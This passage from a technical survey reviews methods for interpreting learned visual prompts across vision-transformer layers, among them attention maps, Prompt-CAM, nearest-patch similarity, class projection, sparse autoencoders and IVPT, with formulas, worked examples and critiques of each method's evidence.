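Here $L$ is the number of layers and $\delta_l$ is the increase allowed without a penalty.

In the paper's component tests, the full method averaged 77.6% over the three groups of VTAB tasks, compared with 75.4% for VPT. A version that left out the path penalty and weighted the other penalties equally at every layer reached 76.6%, so more than half of the gain over VPT came from these equally weighted penalties. Varying the weights by depth added about 0.3 points to that version, the path penalty alone added about 0.5, and the two together added 1.0.

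These penalties don't refer to texture, parts or objects. The sufficiency penalty rewards early layers for separating the classes, which isn't obviously the same as preserving local evidence. Li and colleagues also report that attention from prompts to patches becomes more selective in late layers. But they remove the prompts after each layer, as VPT-Deep does, so those attention weights don't affect the prediction.

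The shortcut test is more relevant to meaning, because it changes what the image contains. PIB was more accurate than VPT when images showed only the foreground (75.6% against 73.1%) and less accurate when they showed only the background (63.4% against 67.8%). This suggests that the model adapted with PIB relies less on backgrounds. But the test covers the whole model, so the change could come from prompts at any depth.

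## Ways to read a prompt's content at each layer

Interpreting a trained prompt requires turning it into something people can understand, such as a heatmap, a collection of similar patches or a list of named concepts. Some methods examine the prompt itself, while others examine what it gathers from the image or how it changes the image tokens. Most methods work better at some layers than at others, and this can be mistaken for a change in the prompts across layers.

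### Attention maps in both directions

An attention map shows the attention weights for one head in one layer as the prompted model processes an image. In the block notation used earlier, row $j$ of $A_{PX}$ contains the weights that prompt $j$ gives to the patches, which show where the prompt gathers information. Column $j$ of $A_{XP}$ contains the weights that the patches give to the prompt, which show which patches it changes. Either set of 196 weights can be arranged on the 14 × 14 patch grid to make a heatmap.

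The column has no fixed sum, because every patch might give the prompt half of its attention or almost none. Dividing by the column's average shows the pattern, and the average itself shows how strong the influence is. The weights also ignore the size of what the prompt adds. If $v_j$ is the prompt's value and $W_O$ is the map that carries this head's output into the residual stream, a better measure for patch $b$ is

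$$c_{bj}=\frac{A_{bj}\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert}{\lVert e_b\rVert},$$

the size of the addition relative to the length of the patch token $e_b$. Without this correction, a prompt with a large weight and a tiny value would look influential.

In VPT-Deep, what a prompt gathers has no effect on the prediction, so only the column map is useful, and only at layers 1–11 of 12. At layer 12, the prompt affects the prediction only through the classification token's attention to it, which is a single number per head with no location in the image. So neither heatmap can show what a prompt in the last layer contributes.

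Depth also changes what a bright patch on the map means. A token entering layer 1 contains information only about its own 16 × 16 pixels, but by layer 11 it may contain information about the whole bird. Two maps can therefore highlight areas of the same size even when the prompts draw on very different amounts of the image.

### Prompt-CAM: one prompt for each class

*PROMPT-CAM* (Chowdhury, Paul and colleagues, 2025) classifies from the prompts' outputs instead of the classification token, so a prompt's row map affects the prediction. In a frozen 12-layer ViT, the main version puts ordinary prompts at layers 1–11 and one prompt per class at layer 12, which makes 200 class prompts for the bird species in CUB. The score for class $c$ is the dot product of its prompt's output with a learned vector $w$ that all the classes share. The model predicts the class with the highest score, and the attention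 from that class's prompt gives one heatmap for each of the 12 heads.

Sharing $w$ encourages the class prompts to attend to different patches. Without the residual connection, the MLP and the prompts' attention to each other, the score would be

$$s_c=\sum_j \alpha^c_j\,(w\cdot v_j),$$

where $\alpha^c_j$ is the attention from class prompt $c$ to patch $j$. The weights sum to one, so if every patch had the same value, every class would get the same score. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each class and could still tell the classes apart. In the full layer, though, the residual connection adds each class prompt's own vector to its output, and the MLP can combine this vector with information about the whole image. The design therefore favours distinct attention but doesn't guarantee it.

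Chowdhury and colleagues find the most important heads by blurring one head at a time, which means replacing its attention with uniform weights, and recomputing the score. They keep blurring the least important head until blurring any other would change the prediction. For most bird species, about four heads are critical. For cardinals, one attends to the black stripe near the beak and another to the red breast.

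Prompt-CAM tests whether the areas highlighted in its heatmaps affect the prediction by adding or deleting parts of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them. It scored 0.61 for insertion, where higher is better, and 0.09 for deletion, where lower is better. The best of three standard heatmap methods scored 0.54 and 0.13. Those methods were applied to a different classifier, so the heatmaps may not account for the whole difference. In a separate test, digitally removing the red wing patch from a Red-winged Blackbird changed the prediction to Bronzed Cowbird.

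Thirty-five people looked at heatmaps for four bird species and ticked the traits that seemed highlighted. They recognised 60% of the listed traits with Prompt-CAM, and 39% and 30% with two other interpretable methods. Random heatmaps would have been a useful control, since people may tick some traits whatever the heatmap shows.

Prompt-CAM trades accuracy for this readability. On CUB, it reached 71.9%, compared with 78.6% for a linear classifier on the same frozen backbone. It also trains new prompts, so its heatmaps don't explain the prompts in an existing VPT model.

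An experiment in the supplement to *PROMPT-CAM* (2025) seems to address depth directly by inserting the class prompts at earlier layers and letting them pass through the layers above. For one blackbird image, prompts inserted at the last layer attended to the red wing patch. Prompts inserted six to eight layers from the end attended to broader regions of the bird, and those inserted 10 or 11 layers from the end attended to scattered, irrelevant areas. One possible reading is that early prompts are coarser.

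However, all of these maps come from the last layer, so they show what an early prompt attends to after several updates, not what it attended to where it entered. Also, as the insertion point moved earlier, fewer layers had ordinary prompts and accuracy fell steadily. The attention may have spread out just because the model was performing worse.

Chowdhury and colleagues trained separate sets of prompts in the last layer to recognise the family, genus and species of fish. For one clownfish, the family prompt attended to the tail and pelvic fin, the genus prompt to the pattern on the body and tail, and the species prompt to the pelvic fin and a double stripe. Prompts at the same depth can therefore be trained to recognise broad or narrow categories, depending on the labels used.

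### Cosine similarity and nearest patches

A simpler method measures the cosine similarity between a prompt and each patch token entering the same layer. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Computing it for every patch in an image gives a heatmap. One can also store the patch tokens from thousands of training images, find those most similar to the prompt and look for what they have in common. If the nearest patches all show feathers, for example, the prompt might represent a texture.

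Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Instance-aware Prompt Tuning*, made such heatmaps at the first layer. Their method, ViaPT, combines ordinary learned prompts with prompts generated from each image. A small convolutional network takes the image's patch tokens and produces a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each of the 768 coordinates. The generated prompts are then

$$p^k=\mu+\sigma\cdot z^k,$$

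where $z^k$ is a vector of random numbers. On a few selected images, the VPT-Deep heatmaps were scattered over the background, while ViaPT's concentrated on places such as a dog's face and the spout of a vase. Xiao and colleagues call these maps "attention" and describe them as semantically meaningful.

That description warrants caution for three reasons. ViaPT computes its generated prompts from the same patches it then compares them with, so some similarity may be built in. All the generated prompts for an image share one mean and one standard deviation and differ only in their random numbers, so one is unlikely to represent the face and another the ears. The maps also omit the query and key projections, so a patch could have low cosine similarity to a prompt and still attend to it strongly.

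The choice of layer is also a problem, because a patch token before layer 1 contains only its pixel values and position. A match there means a similar colour, pattern or location, so a heatmap that covers a dog's face doesn't show that the prompt represents faces. The paper gives no scores for the heatmaps and shows no other layer, so the heatmaps can't support a claim about depth.

A prompt's nearest training patches are easier to interpret than a few chosen heatmaps, but they can depend on how the prompt was initialized. Some methods initialize prompts with patch tokens. If training barely moves such a prompt, its nearest neighbour will be the patch it started from, whether or not the model uses that patch's content.

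### A warning from language models

Even a close match may be weak evidence of what a prompt does. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained prompts for the language model GPT-2 and translated each prompt vector into the word with the most similar embedding. They found they could train prompts that translated into almost any text they chose and still did their task well.

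To do this, they added a penalty to the usual training error $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(p)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(p)+\gamma\,\frac{\lVert p-E(t)\rVert^2}{L}.$$

Here $E(t)$ contains the embeddings of the chosen text $t$, $L$ is the number of prompt vectors, and $\gamma$, usually 0.01, controls how closely the prompt has to match $E(t)$. The 62 texts included instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web.

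Accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive or negative fell only from 92.4% to 91.9%, while the prompts' nearest words had a 98% overlap with the chosen texts. One prompt that translated into a line of code scored 50.5% on a five-way version of the task, about the same as unconstrained prompts. Prompts that translated into a correct description of their task did no better than those that translated into irrelevant text.

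Khashabi and colleagues explain that infinitely many vectors share the same nearest word, and that small differences between these vectors can have large effects after many layers. These differences could therefore matter more for shallow prompts, which pass through more layers. If so, nearest patches would be a less reliable guide to shallow prompts than to deep ones, and this would bias a comparison across depth.

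The experiment shows that a prompt can work well without resembling anything related to its task, so a nearest-patch description is best treated as a guess to check by changing or removing the prompt. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such misleading matches, because the researchers deliberately trained the prompts towards unrelated text. Image patches also vary continuously, whereas words come from a fixed vocabulary.

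### Why layers 2 and 11 need separate baselines

A similarity of 0.6 between a prompt and a patch at layer 11 isn't necessarily a closer match than one of 0.4 at layer 2. Dot products grow with vector length, and each layer can change the length of a token's vector. Cosine similarity corrects for length, but all the tokens in a layer may share a large common component. Any prompt that points in the direction of that component will then look similar to every patch.

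Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, deal with this problem in CLIP's text embeddings by subtracting the average embedding before comparing them. For visual prompts, one can instead compare a prompt's similarity to the patches of interest with its similarity to patches in general. If $s_i$ is the average similarity at layer $i$ between the prompt and, say, wing patches, the normalised score is

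$$\tilde{s}_i=\frac{s_i-m_i}{d_i},$$

where $m_i$ and $d_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same prompt's similarity to random patches at that layer.

In an invented example, a prompt at layer 2 has a similarity of 0.45 to wing patches and 0.20 to patches in general, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Its normalised score for wings is 2.5, because 0.45 is 2.5 standard deviations above 0.20. A prompt at layer 11 has a similarity of 0.65 to wing patches and 0.60 to patches in general, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so its score is 1. The layer 11 prompt is more similar to wing patches, but its similarity is less specific to them.

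The whole procedure also needs to be run on untrained prompts, because any vector has some nearest patches, and the best match among thousands can look impressive by chance. Running it on randomly chosen patch tokens shows whether a change from textures at layer 2 to whole birds at layer 11 is specific to prompts.

Different layers have different feature spaces, even after the scores are normalised. A direction that represents green at layer 2 may represent something else at layer 11, so comparing prompt vectors directly across layers can be misleading. It is safer to describe each prompt within its own layer and then compare the descriptions, ideally using the same images for both layers and raters who don't know which layer each prompt comes from.

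### Projection into class space

Another approach translates a vector inside the network into class scores. Researchers call the language-model version the logit lens, which, as Lim and colleagues explain, applies a model's final classification or decoding layer to its intermediate outputs. For a prompt state $z_i$ in VPT-Shallow, this gives

$$\ell_i=W\,\mathrm{LN}(z_i),$$

where LN is the network's final layer normalisation and $W$ contains the classifier's weights. The output is a ranked list of classes, such as "Cactus Wren" followed by "House Wren".

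VPT-Deep discards the prompt states, so it makes more sense to project what a prompt adds to the classification token. For prompt $j$, this is $\sum_h A^h_{xj}W^h_O v^h_j$, where $x$ is the classification token and the sum runs over the heads. The result shows which classes the addition directly favours. It leaves out the prompt's indirect effects through later layers, such as changes to patches that the classification token attends to afterwards. Shallow prompts have more layers after them in which these effects can occur, so the method probably understates their contribution.

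The classifier was trained on the classification token from the final layer, and vectors from early layers may represent the same information differently. Applying it to a prompt at layer 2 could therefore produce a meaningless list of classes even if the prompt's content is specific. Fitting a linear map from each layer to the last one can reduce this mismatch, but some of the class information may then come from the map. Random vectors and ordinary tokens from the same layer can serve as baselines.

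Class projection is mainly useful for identifying the categories a prompt represents, because the output contains no textures or parts. The classifier's classes also limit the result. For example, a classifier trained on 200 bird species gives scores only for individual species, so detecting a prompt that favours wrens in general requires checking whether it raises the scores of all the wrens and few other birds.

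### Sparse-autoencoder features with and without prompts

Sparse autoencoders can describe a wider range of concepts. Lim and colleagues trained one with 49,152 features, called PatchSAE, on all the tokens at layer 11 of 12 in the image encoder of an unprompted CLIP model. They then applied the same autoencoder to a version of CLIP adapted with MaPLe, a method that adds learned prompts to both the image and text encoders.

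For each class, they counted how many patches activated each feature and compared the most active features before and after adaptation. The table shows four of their 11 datasets. The feature counts are averages per class.

| Dataset | Features active in both | Active only before | Active only after | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 11.05 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 69.9% → 73.8% |
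| Flowers | 10.81 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 56.3% → 88.1% |
| Textures | 8.85 | 0.32 | 1.68 | 53.1% → 75.2% |
| Satellite images | 6.90 | 0.50 | 4.10 | 42.6% → 73.1% |

Adaptation raised accuracy on flower images by almost 32 points, but the most active features hardly changed. When Lim and colleagues turned off all but a class's most active features, the adapted model still classified better than the original with the same number of features. From these results, they conclude that adaptation mostly reuses existing concepts. The main exception is satellite images, where several features became active that weren't among the most active before.

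This is only partly evidence about visual prompts. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with an embedding of each class name, and MaPLe's text prompts change those embeddings, so the gain on flowers could come mostly from the text encoder. The experiments changed the classifier by switching the text and image encoders together, so they can't separate the effects of the two encoders.

The results also don't show what prompts at layer 11 represent. MaPLe adds prompts only at the input and the first few layers, so the features at layer 11 reflect the accumulated effects of those prompts. To study a prompt at layer 3, one would use an autoencoder trained at that layer to compare the image tokens leaving it with and without the prompt. Applying the autoencoder to the prompt itself would be less reliable, because the autoencoder was trained on image and class tokens.

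Lim and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for layers 2, 5, 8 and 11 of unprompted CLIP. For a patch from a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, the top features at layer 11 represented the bridge, while those at layers 5 and 8 responded to its triangular shape. The features at layer 2 were harder to interpret. This fits the trend in the backbone towards more abstract features at deeper layers, but it is one example and involves no prompts.

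The same settings may not be fair at every layer. In Lim and colleagues' training figures, an average token activated 243 features at layer 2, 299 at layer 5, 182 at layer 8 and 149 at layer 11. The average active feature was about 4.5 times as strong at layer 11 as at layer 2. The threshold of 0.2 that they used at layer 11 would therefore exclude many more of the active features at layer 2, making the shallow layer appear to contain fewer concepts.

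The raw reconstruction error was five times as large at layer 11 as at layer 2. That might mean the autoencoder worked less well there, or that the vectors varied more. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a standard that is easier to compare across layers, choosing an autoencoder for each layer that leaves less than 15% of the variance unexplained. Anyone using these autoencoders for prompts should also check that the error doesn't rise when the prompts are present, because content that the features can't describe ends up in the error.

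Using a separate autoencoder for each layer creates another difficulty, because feature 300 at layer 5 has no connection to feature 300 at layer 6. However, the same study's method of tracing effects between features can link features across layers. In the supervised ViT, turning off the linked features at one layer weakened those at later layers by about 55% on average, compared with 36% for random sets of features. Researchers could use these links to follow a prompt's effects from texture to part to object, if the effects do progress that way.

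To describe a feature's category level, Lim and colleagues measure the entropy of the class labels among the images that activate it, weighted by activation. The entropy is zero if the feature responds to only one class. It would be high both for a feature that responds to dogs in general and for one that responds to blue, so they also measure how far apart the labels are in ImageNet's class order, which roughly follows WordNet. Dog breeds are close together in that order, while blue things are spread across it. The patches that activate a feature also show its spatial extent, so this method can address more senses of granularity than the others if the autoencoders are comparable across layers.

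### Describing text prompts in words

The August 2026 paper by Kamiya and colleagues describes prompts in ordinary words, but it studies only text prompts. They examined CoOp, a method that replaces the words "a photo of a" before a class name with learned vectors. The image encoder was a ResNet-50, not a vision transformer. They analysed only the final text embedding of each class, so the results don't show what prompts represent at individual layers.

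Their method, PromptSpLiCE, expresses each embedding as a combination of a few of the 10,000 most common words in image captions. With $\tilde{z}$ as the centred embedding and the columns of $\tilde{C}$ as the centred word embeddings, it finds the weights

$$w^*=\arg\min_{w\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\lVert\tilde{C}w-\tilde{z}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero. Comparing the words with the largest weights before and after training shows what has changed.

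Across 11 datasets, an average of only 1.6 of the original top 10 words remained in the top 10, and 6.8 fell below 100th place. For the satellite class "Annual Crop Land", "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top 10, and "defend" and "baseman" entered it. Datasets with larger changes tended to have larger gains in accuracy (a correlation of 0.64), but much of this correlation may come from satellite images, which had by far the largest gain.

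The model probably didn't come to associate farmland with baseball. Accurately reconstructing each learned embedding took about 450 words, so the top 10 words give only a partial description. Many words also have similar embeddings and can replace one another in the solution. Kamiya and colleagues acknowledge both problems but didn't test whether changing a word's weight would change the predictions.

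Their results seem to contradict those of Lim and colleagues, who found that most concepts stayed the same. But they examined CLIP's text embeddings, while Lim and colleagues examined its image features. If the text embeddings change a lot while the image features stay much the same, adaptation would look like a new mapping from old concepts to classes, as Lim and colleagues describe. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies used different prompt methods and image encoders.

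Decomposing visual prompts in a similar way would require a dictionary of concept vectors for each layer, because CLIP's word embeddings match only its final image embedding. Labelled features from a separate autoencoder at each layer could serve as these dictionaries.

### What each method can detect

In this table, "extent" means how much of the image a concept covers. Judging whether a region is a part or a whole also requires images with outlined parts.

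| Method | Object read | Sense of granularity it can detect | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-to-patch attention | What a prompt gathers from one image | Extent; part or whole | Has no effect on predictions in VPT-Deep |
| Patch-to-prompt attention | Where a prompt changes the image tokens | Extent; part or whole | Ignores the size of the change unless corrected, and has no effect on predictions at the last layer |
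| Prompt-CAM | Attention of class prompts in the last layer | Extent; part or whole | Requires new prompts and covers one layer |
| Cosine similarity and nearest patches | A learned or generated prompt, or a prompt state | Part or whole; abstraction, if people label the patches | A close match may have nothing to do with the prompt's function |
| Class-space projection | A prompt state, or a prompt's addition to the classification token | Category level | Works poorly at early layers and misses indirect effects |
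| Sparse-autoencoder comparison | Image tokens with and without prompts | All four senses, with labelled features and outlined parts | Differences between autoencoders can look like differences between layers |
| Word decomposition | The final embedding of a text prompt | Category level; abstraction | Covers no visual prompts or layers, and similar words can replace one another |

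## How IVPT ties prompts to image regions across layers

Interpretable Visual Prompt Tuning (IVPT), which Wang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, builds each prompt from a region of the image, so anyone can look up which patches went into it. Most other methods start interpreting prompts only after training has finished. IVPT adds prompts only to the last four layers (9–12 in a 12-layer ViT and 21–24 in the 24-layer version of DINOv2).

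At each of these layers, IVPT sorts the patches into regions and averages the patch tokens in each region. It then merges the averages into four vectors and inserts them as prompts. After the last layer, it sorts the patches once more, into four larger regions, and classifies the image from their averages. Training uses only the class label of each image, with no outlines or names of parts.

### From patches to a generated prompt

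Each layer has its own set of $m$ concept prototypes $q_1,\dots,q_m$, which are learned vectors of the same width as a patch token. For patch $b$ with token $e_b$, IVPT computes how well each prototype matches:

$$a_{kb}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert e_b-q_k\rVert^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{m}\exp(-\lVert e_b-q_l\rVert^2)}+\beta_{kb}.$$

The first term is larger for closer prototypes and sums to one across all prototypes. The second term, $\beta_{kb}$, comes from a learned position map that contains one number for each prototype at each place on the patch grid. The map is the same for every image.

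Each patch then goes to the prototype with the highest value, and only that value survives:

$$r_{kb}=\begin{cases}a_{kb} & \text{if prototype } k \text{ has the highest value for patch } b,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The patches with $r_{kb}$ above zero form the concept region of prototype $k$. The generated prompt is their weighted average:

$$p_k=\frac{\sum_b r_{kb}\,e_b}{\sum_b r_{kb}}.$$

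The prototype only selects patches and never enters the network, so the content of the prompt comes from the image. If no patches in an image are assigned to a prototype, the formula gives 0/0, so an implementation has to handle absent concepts separately.

### Four patches and two prototypes

In this invented example, each token has two numbers instead of 768. The wing prototype is (1, 0) and the sky prototype is (0, 1). The position map adds 0.1 to the wing's value at the wing edge and is zero everywhere else.

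| Patch | Token | Squared distance to wing, sky | Values before the position map | Values after it | Region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing centre | (2, 0) | 1, 5 | 0.98, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02 | Wing |
| Wing tip | (1, 0.5) | 0.25, 1.25 | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.73, 0.27 | Wing |
| Wing edge | (1, 1) | 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.60, 0.50 | Wing |
| Open sky | (0, 2) | 5, 1 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.02, 0.98 | Sky |

For the wing centre, the two exponentials are $e^{-1}$ and $e^{-5}$, and the first makes up 98% of their sum. The wing region has three patches, so its prompt is

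$$p_{\text{wing}}=\frac{0.98\,(2,0)+0.73\,(1,0.5)+0.60\,(1,1)}{0.98+0.73+0.60}\approx(1.42,\,0.42).$$

The sky region has only one patch, so the sky prompt is that patch's token, (0, 2). If the position map had subtracted 0.1 instead of adding it, the edge patch would have fallen in the sky region. The wing prompt would then be (1.57, 0.21) and the sky prompt (0.34, 1.66).

The match values are relative, so a high value doesn't mean that a patch closely resembles its prototype. A patch with the token (9, 5) would be far from both prototypes, at squared distances of 89 and 97, but its match value for the wing prototype would still be more than 0.99. Every patch has to be assigned to some prototype, even if it shows something that no prototype represents.

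Wang and colleagues describe the values as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't keep them in that range because it adds the position map after the softmax. The softmax term can't exceed 1, so if one prototype's map value at a position is more than 1 above every other prototype's, that position is assigned to it in every photograph. A concept region can therefore partly reflect where things usually appear in the frame.

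Since each patch belongs to one region, IVPT's concepts have to divide up the image. A patch can't count as both "red" and "wing", even though both descriptions may be true of it. This division suits parts better than colours or textures, which often cut across parts.

### Losses that shape the regions

Training on classification alone wouldn't make the regions meaningful, because a model could put all the useful patches in one region or scatter them. IVPT therefore takes extra training penalties from *PDiscoFormer* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2024), a method for finding object parts without part labels. Earlier penalties of this kind assumed that parts are small and compact, which suits a beak but not a snake's body or an open wing. PDiscoFormer allows a part to be any size and to consist of several pieces.

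The formulas below use $K$ foreground prototypes and one background prototype. In them, $A_k(x)$ is the map of prototype $k$'s values over image $x$, and $v_k$ is the vector averaged from that prototype's region.

The orthogonality loss makes the parts distinct by penalising similarity between their vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\perp}=\sum_{k}\sum_{l\neq k}\cos(v_k,v_l).$$

The equivariance loss makes regions follow the object when the image changes. Training shifts, rotates or rescales the image with a random transformation $T$, computes the maps again, reverses the transformation and compares the result with the original maps:

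$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{eq}}=1-\frac1K\sum_k \cos\bigl(A_k(x),\,T^{-1}A_k(T(x))\bigr).$$

If a wing moves to the left, its region should move to the left too.

Two presence losses prevent prototypes from going unused. With $\bar a$ for values averaged over a few neighbouring patches, and $x_1,\dots,x_B$ for the images in a training batch, they are

$$\mathcal{L}_{p_1}=1-\frac1K\sum_k\max_{t,b}\,\bar a_{kb}(x_t),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{p_0}=-\frac1B\sum_{t}\log\max_b\, w_b\,\bar a_{\mathrm{bg},b}(x_t).$$

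The first loss term encourages each foreground part to appear somewhere in the batch, but not necessarily in every image, since a part such as a bird's legs may be hidden. The second term encourages the background to appear in every image. It weights each position by $w_b$, which is 0 at the centre, 0.5 at the middle of each side and 1 in the corners, so it favours backgrounds near the border.

The last two losses tidy up the maps:

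$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ent}}=-\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k,b}a_{kb}\log a_{kb},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tv}}=\frac1n\sum_{k,b}\lvert\nabla a_{kb}\rvert .$$

The entropy loss is low when each patch clearly belongs to one part. The total variation loss adds up the changes between neighbouring patches. A row of values 1, 1, 0, 0 changes once and a row of 1, 0, 1, 0 changes three times, so the loss is lower for connected regions than for scattered ones, though it doesn't require a region to be in one piece.

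Aniraj and colleagues removed the losses one at a time and compared the resulting parts with human annotations. The table reports agreement as the adjusted Rand index, which is 100% when two groupings of points agree completely and about 0% when they agree only by chance. The model found 16 parts on the CUB bird dataset and 25 on PartImageNet, which covers animals and vehicles.

| Loss removed | Agreement with bird parts | Bird accuracy | Agreement with PartImageNet parts |
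|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 88.7% | 59.3% |
| Orthogonality | 50.9% | 88.6% | 58.9% |
| Equivariance | 30.6% | 83.7% | 54.2% |
| Foreground presence | 34.3% | 89.0% | 58.3% |
| Background presence | 43.1% | 83.6% | 49.1% |
| Entropy | 45.7% | 88.2% | 54.5% |
| Total variation | 51.8% | 80.2% | 25.4% |

The equivariance loss matters most for agreement with bird parts. The total variation loss matters most on PartImageNet, where removing it caused background patches to be wrongly included in the parts. Without the background presence loss, the model treated the background as another part of the object. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the parts make sense, since removing the foreground presence loss slightly improved accuracy on birds but reduced agreement with the annotated parts by more than 20 points.

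These figures are for PDiscoFormer, which finds parts only in the backbone's final output. It also adds random noise when assigning patches to prototypes, whereas IVPT uses the position map and a firm choice of the top prototype. IVPT averages the losses over all the layers where it uses prototypes, so their relative importance could differ from that in PDiscoFormer.

The orthogonality loss may also work against some natural concepts. A bird's head and wing often share a colour or texture, but the loss discourages their vectors from reflecting that similarity. In 2026, the PDiscoFormer team replaced it with a version that first subtracts the average of the foreground part vectors, then penalises only the similarities that remain.

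### Linking each layer to four final regions

The number of prototypes falls with depth. Including the background, the last four layers have 17, 14, 11 and 8 prototypes, followed by four coarse prototypes after the final layer. Wang and colleagues chose these numbers because they expected shallower layers to contain finer and more varied features.

The 17 prompts at the first of these layers don't enter the network separately. IVPT first merges them into $n=4$ groups. A learned linear map gives each prompt a score for each group and for the background, and the prompt goes to the group with

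$$y_k=\arg\max_{i\in\{0,\dots,n\}}\bigl(s_{ki}+\gamma_{ki}\bigr),$$

where $s_{ki}$ is the score of prompt $k$ for group $i$, group 0 is the background and $\gamma_{ki}$ is random noise. This procedure, called Gumbel-Softmax, uses noise from a distribution that makes each group win with exactly its softmax probability. A firm choice has no useful gradient, so the procedure uses a smooth approximation of the choice when it computes the training signal. Prompts can then move from one group to another during training.

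IVPT averages the prompts in each group and passes the result through layer normalisation and a small network:

$$\bar p_i=\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{k\in S_i}p_k,\qquad p_i^{\mathrm{fused}}=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\bar p_i)).$$

Here $S_i$ is the set of prompts in group $i$. The four fused prompts enter the transformer layer. The same steps happen at the next layer, with 14 prototypes and that layer's patch tokens.

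The average gives each prompt equal weight, regardless of the size of its region. If a group contains a 10-patch eye and a 90-patch crown, each contributes half, so a typical eye patch counts nine times as much as a typical crown patch. Small details can therefore have a large influence on a fused prompt, but the region map doesn't show this.

Another loss makes the groups correspond to the four final regions. If $R_k$ is the map of the values $r_{kb}$, and $R^c_i$ is the map of coarse region $i$ after the last layer, the region consistency loss is

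$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{con}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\Bigl(\sum_{k\in S_i}R_k,\;R^c_i\Bigr).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. Suppose the coarse head region covers two patches, and the head's group contains a beak region on one patch and an eye region on the other. Together they match the head region, so the loss is zero. If the eye region spreads onto the neck, the loss rises. Training can then reduce it by shrinking the eye region, moving the eye prompt to another group, or extending the head region, since the formula doesn't hold coarse regions fixed.

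The total training loss is the equally weighted sum of the classification loss, the part-shaping losses and the consistency loss, so training favors small regions that fit together into large ones.

These links affect what IVPT can show about depth. IVPT links each layer directly to the four final regions, but its consistency loss doesn't link the 17 concepts at layer 9 to the 14 at layer 10. Two concepts in neighbouring layers are related only if they belong to the same final group. The grouping also depends on the prompts, which depend on the image, so the same prototype could belong to the head in one photograph and to the body in another.

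The fused prompts differ less across layers than the prototype counts suggest. Every layer has four of them, and the consistency loss trains all four sets to cover the same four coarse regions. If the loss works perfectly, a prompt inserted at layer 9 draws on an area as large as its counterpart at layer 12. The fine regions exist only before the merge, so the 17 generated prompts would cover smaller regions than the 8 at a deeper layer, but the prompts that actually enter those two layers might not differ in extent.

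The MLP also makes the fused prompts harder to interpret. It can turn an average into almost any vector, including one that hardly changes between images. The region map shows which patches went into the MLP, but not which of their properties remain in its output.

### A class score for each concept

Instead of classifying from the classification token, IVPT uses the four coarse prototypes to find regions in the patch tokens that leave the last layer and averages the tokens in each region. Each of the four resulting vectors, $p_k^N$, has its own linear classifier, and the final score for each class is the average of the four:

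$$s_k=\mathrm{Head}_k(p_k^N),\qquad s=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}s_k .$$

A concept's importance for a class is therefore its own score for that class. Wang and colleagues show these scores in bar charts beside the regions. One concept has an importance of 0.43 for a photograph of a Cactus Wren, and another has 0.37 for a Forster's Tern.

The scores add up exactly to the prediction, which is not true of many heatmap methods. But the differences between classes decide which class is predicted. Suppose the head scores 6 for wren and 2 for tern, the wing 3 and 4, the belly 1 and 1, and the tail 2 and 1. The averages are 3 for wren and 2 for tern, so the prediction is wren. The head accounts for most of wren's lead, the wing reduces it, and the belly doesn't affect it, although the belly's score isn't zero.

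Only the four final concepts have such scores. The 17 prompts at the shallowest layer influence the prediction through all the later processing, and this calculation can't measure how important any one of them is.

Because IVPT classifies from patch tokens, prompts in the last layer can also affect the classification through particular places in the image, which they can't do in VPT-Deep. They do this by changing the patch tokens that the final regions average.

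### What training changes besides the prompts

IVPT stores no prompt vectors, so training adjusts other parts of the model. Wang and colleagues' main text describes the backbone as frozen, but their training details include some of its parameters among those that change:

- the concept prototypes and position maps
- the fusion layers, which group the generated prompts and transform each group's average
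- the separate classifiers for the final concepts
- the backbone's classification token and position embeddings
- the register tokens in DINOv2, which are extra tokens that belong to no patch, or a similar extra token in DeiT, a supervised ViT.

The backbone's attention and MLP weights stay fixed. But the position embeddings enter before layer 1, so training them can change the features at every layer, including the first eight, where IVPT uses no prompts. The patch tokens that IVPT sorts by prototype at layer 9 may therefore differ from those in the original backbone.

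PDiscoFormer trains the same backbone tokens. With 16 parts on the bird dataset, training them raised accuracy from 85.1% to 88.7% and agreement with the annotated parts from 50.0% to 55.8%. IVPT's learning rate for these tokens is 200 times PDiscoFormer's starting rate, though the two methods also differ in other settings. Some of what IVPT learns could be in these tokens rather than in its prompts.

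The published parameter count covers only part of this list. For ViT-B, the 50 prototypes contain 38,400 numbers. The position maps contain 68,450, because images of 518 × 518 pixels give a grid of 37 × 37 patches. Together they equal about 0.12% of the backbone. At that resolution, the position embeddings contain about 1.05 million numbers, almost ten times as many, and the fusion layers and classifiers add more. The region steps make training only 4.8% slower than ordinary visual prompt tuning and increase the time to process an image by only 5.2%.

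### What a region's average contains

A prompt built from a wing region is an average of the patch tokens on the wing. By layer 9, each of those tokens has been through eight rounds of attention, so it may also describe the rest of the bird. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues measured how much information leaks between parts this way in *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026).

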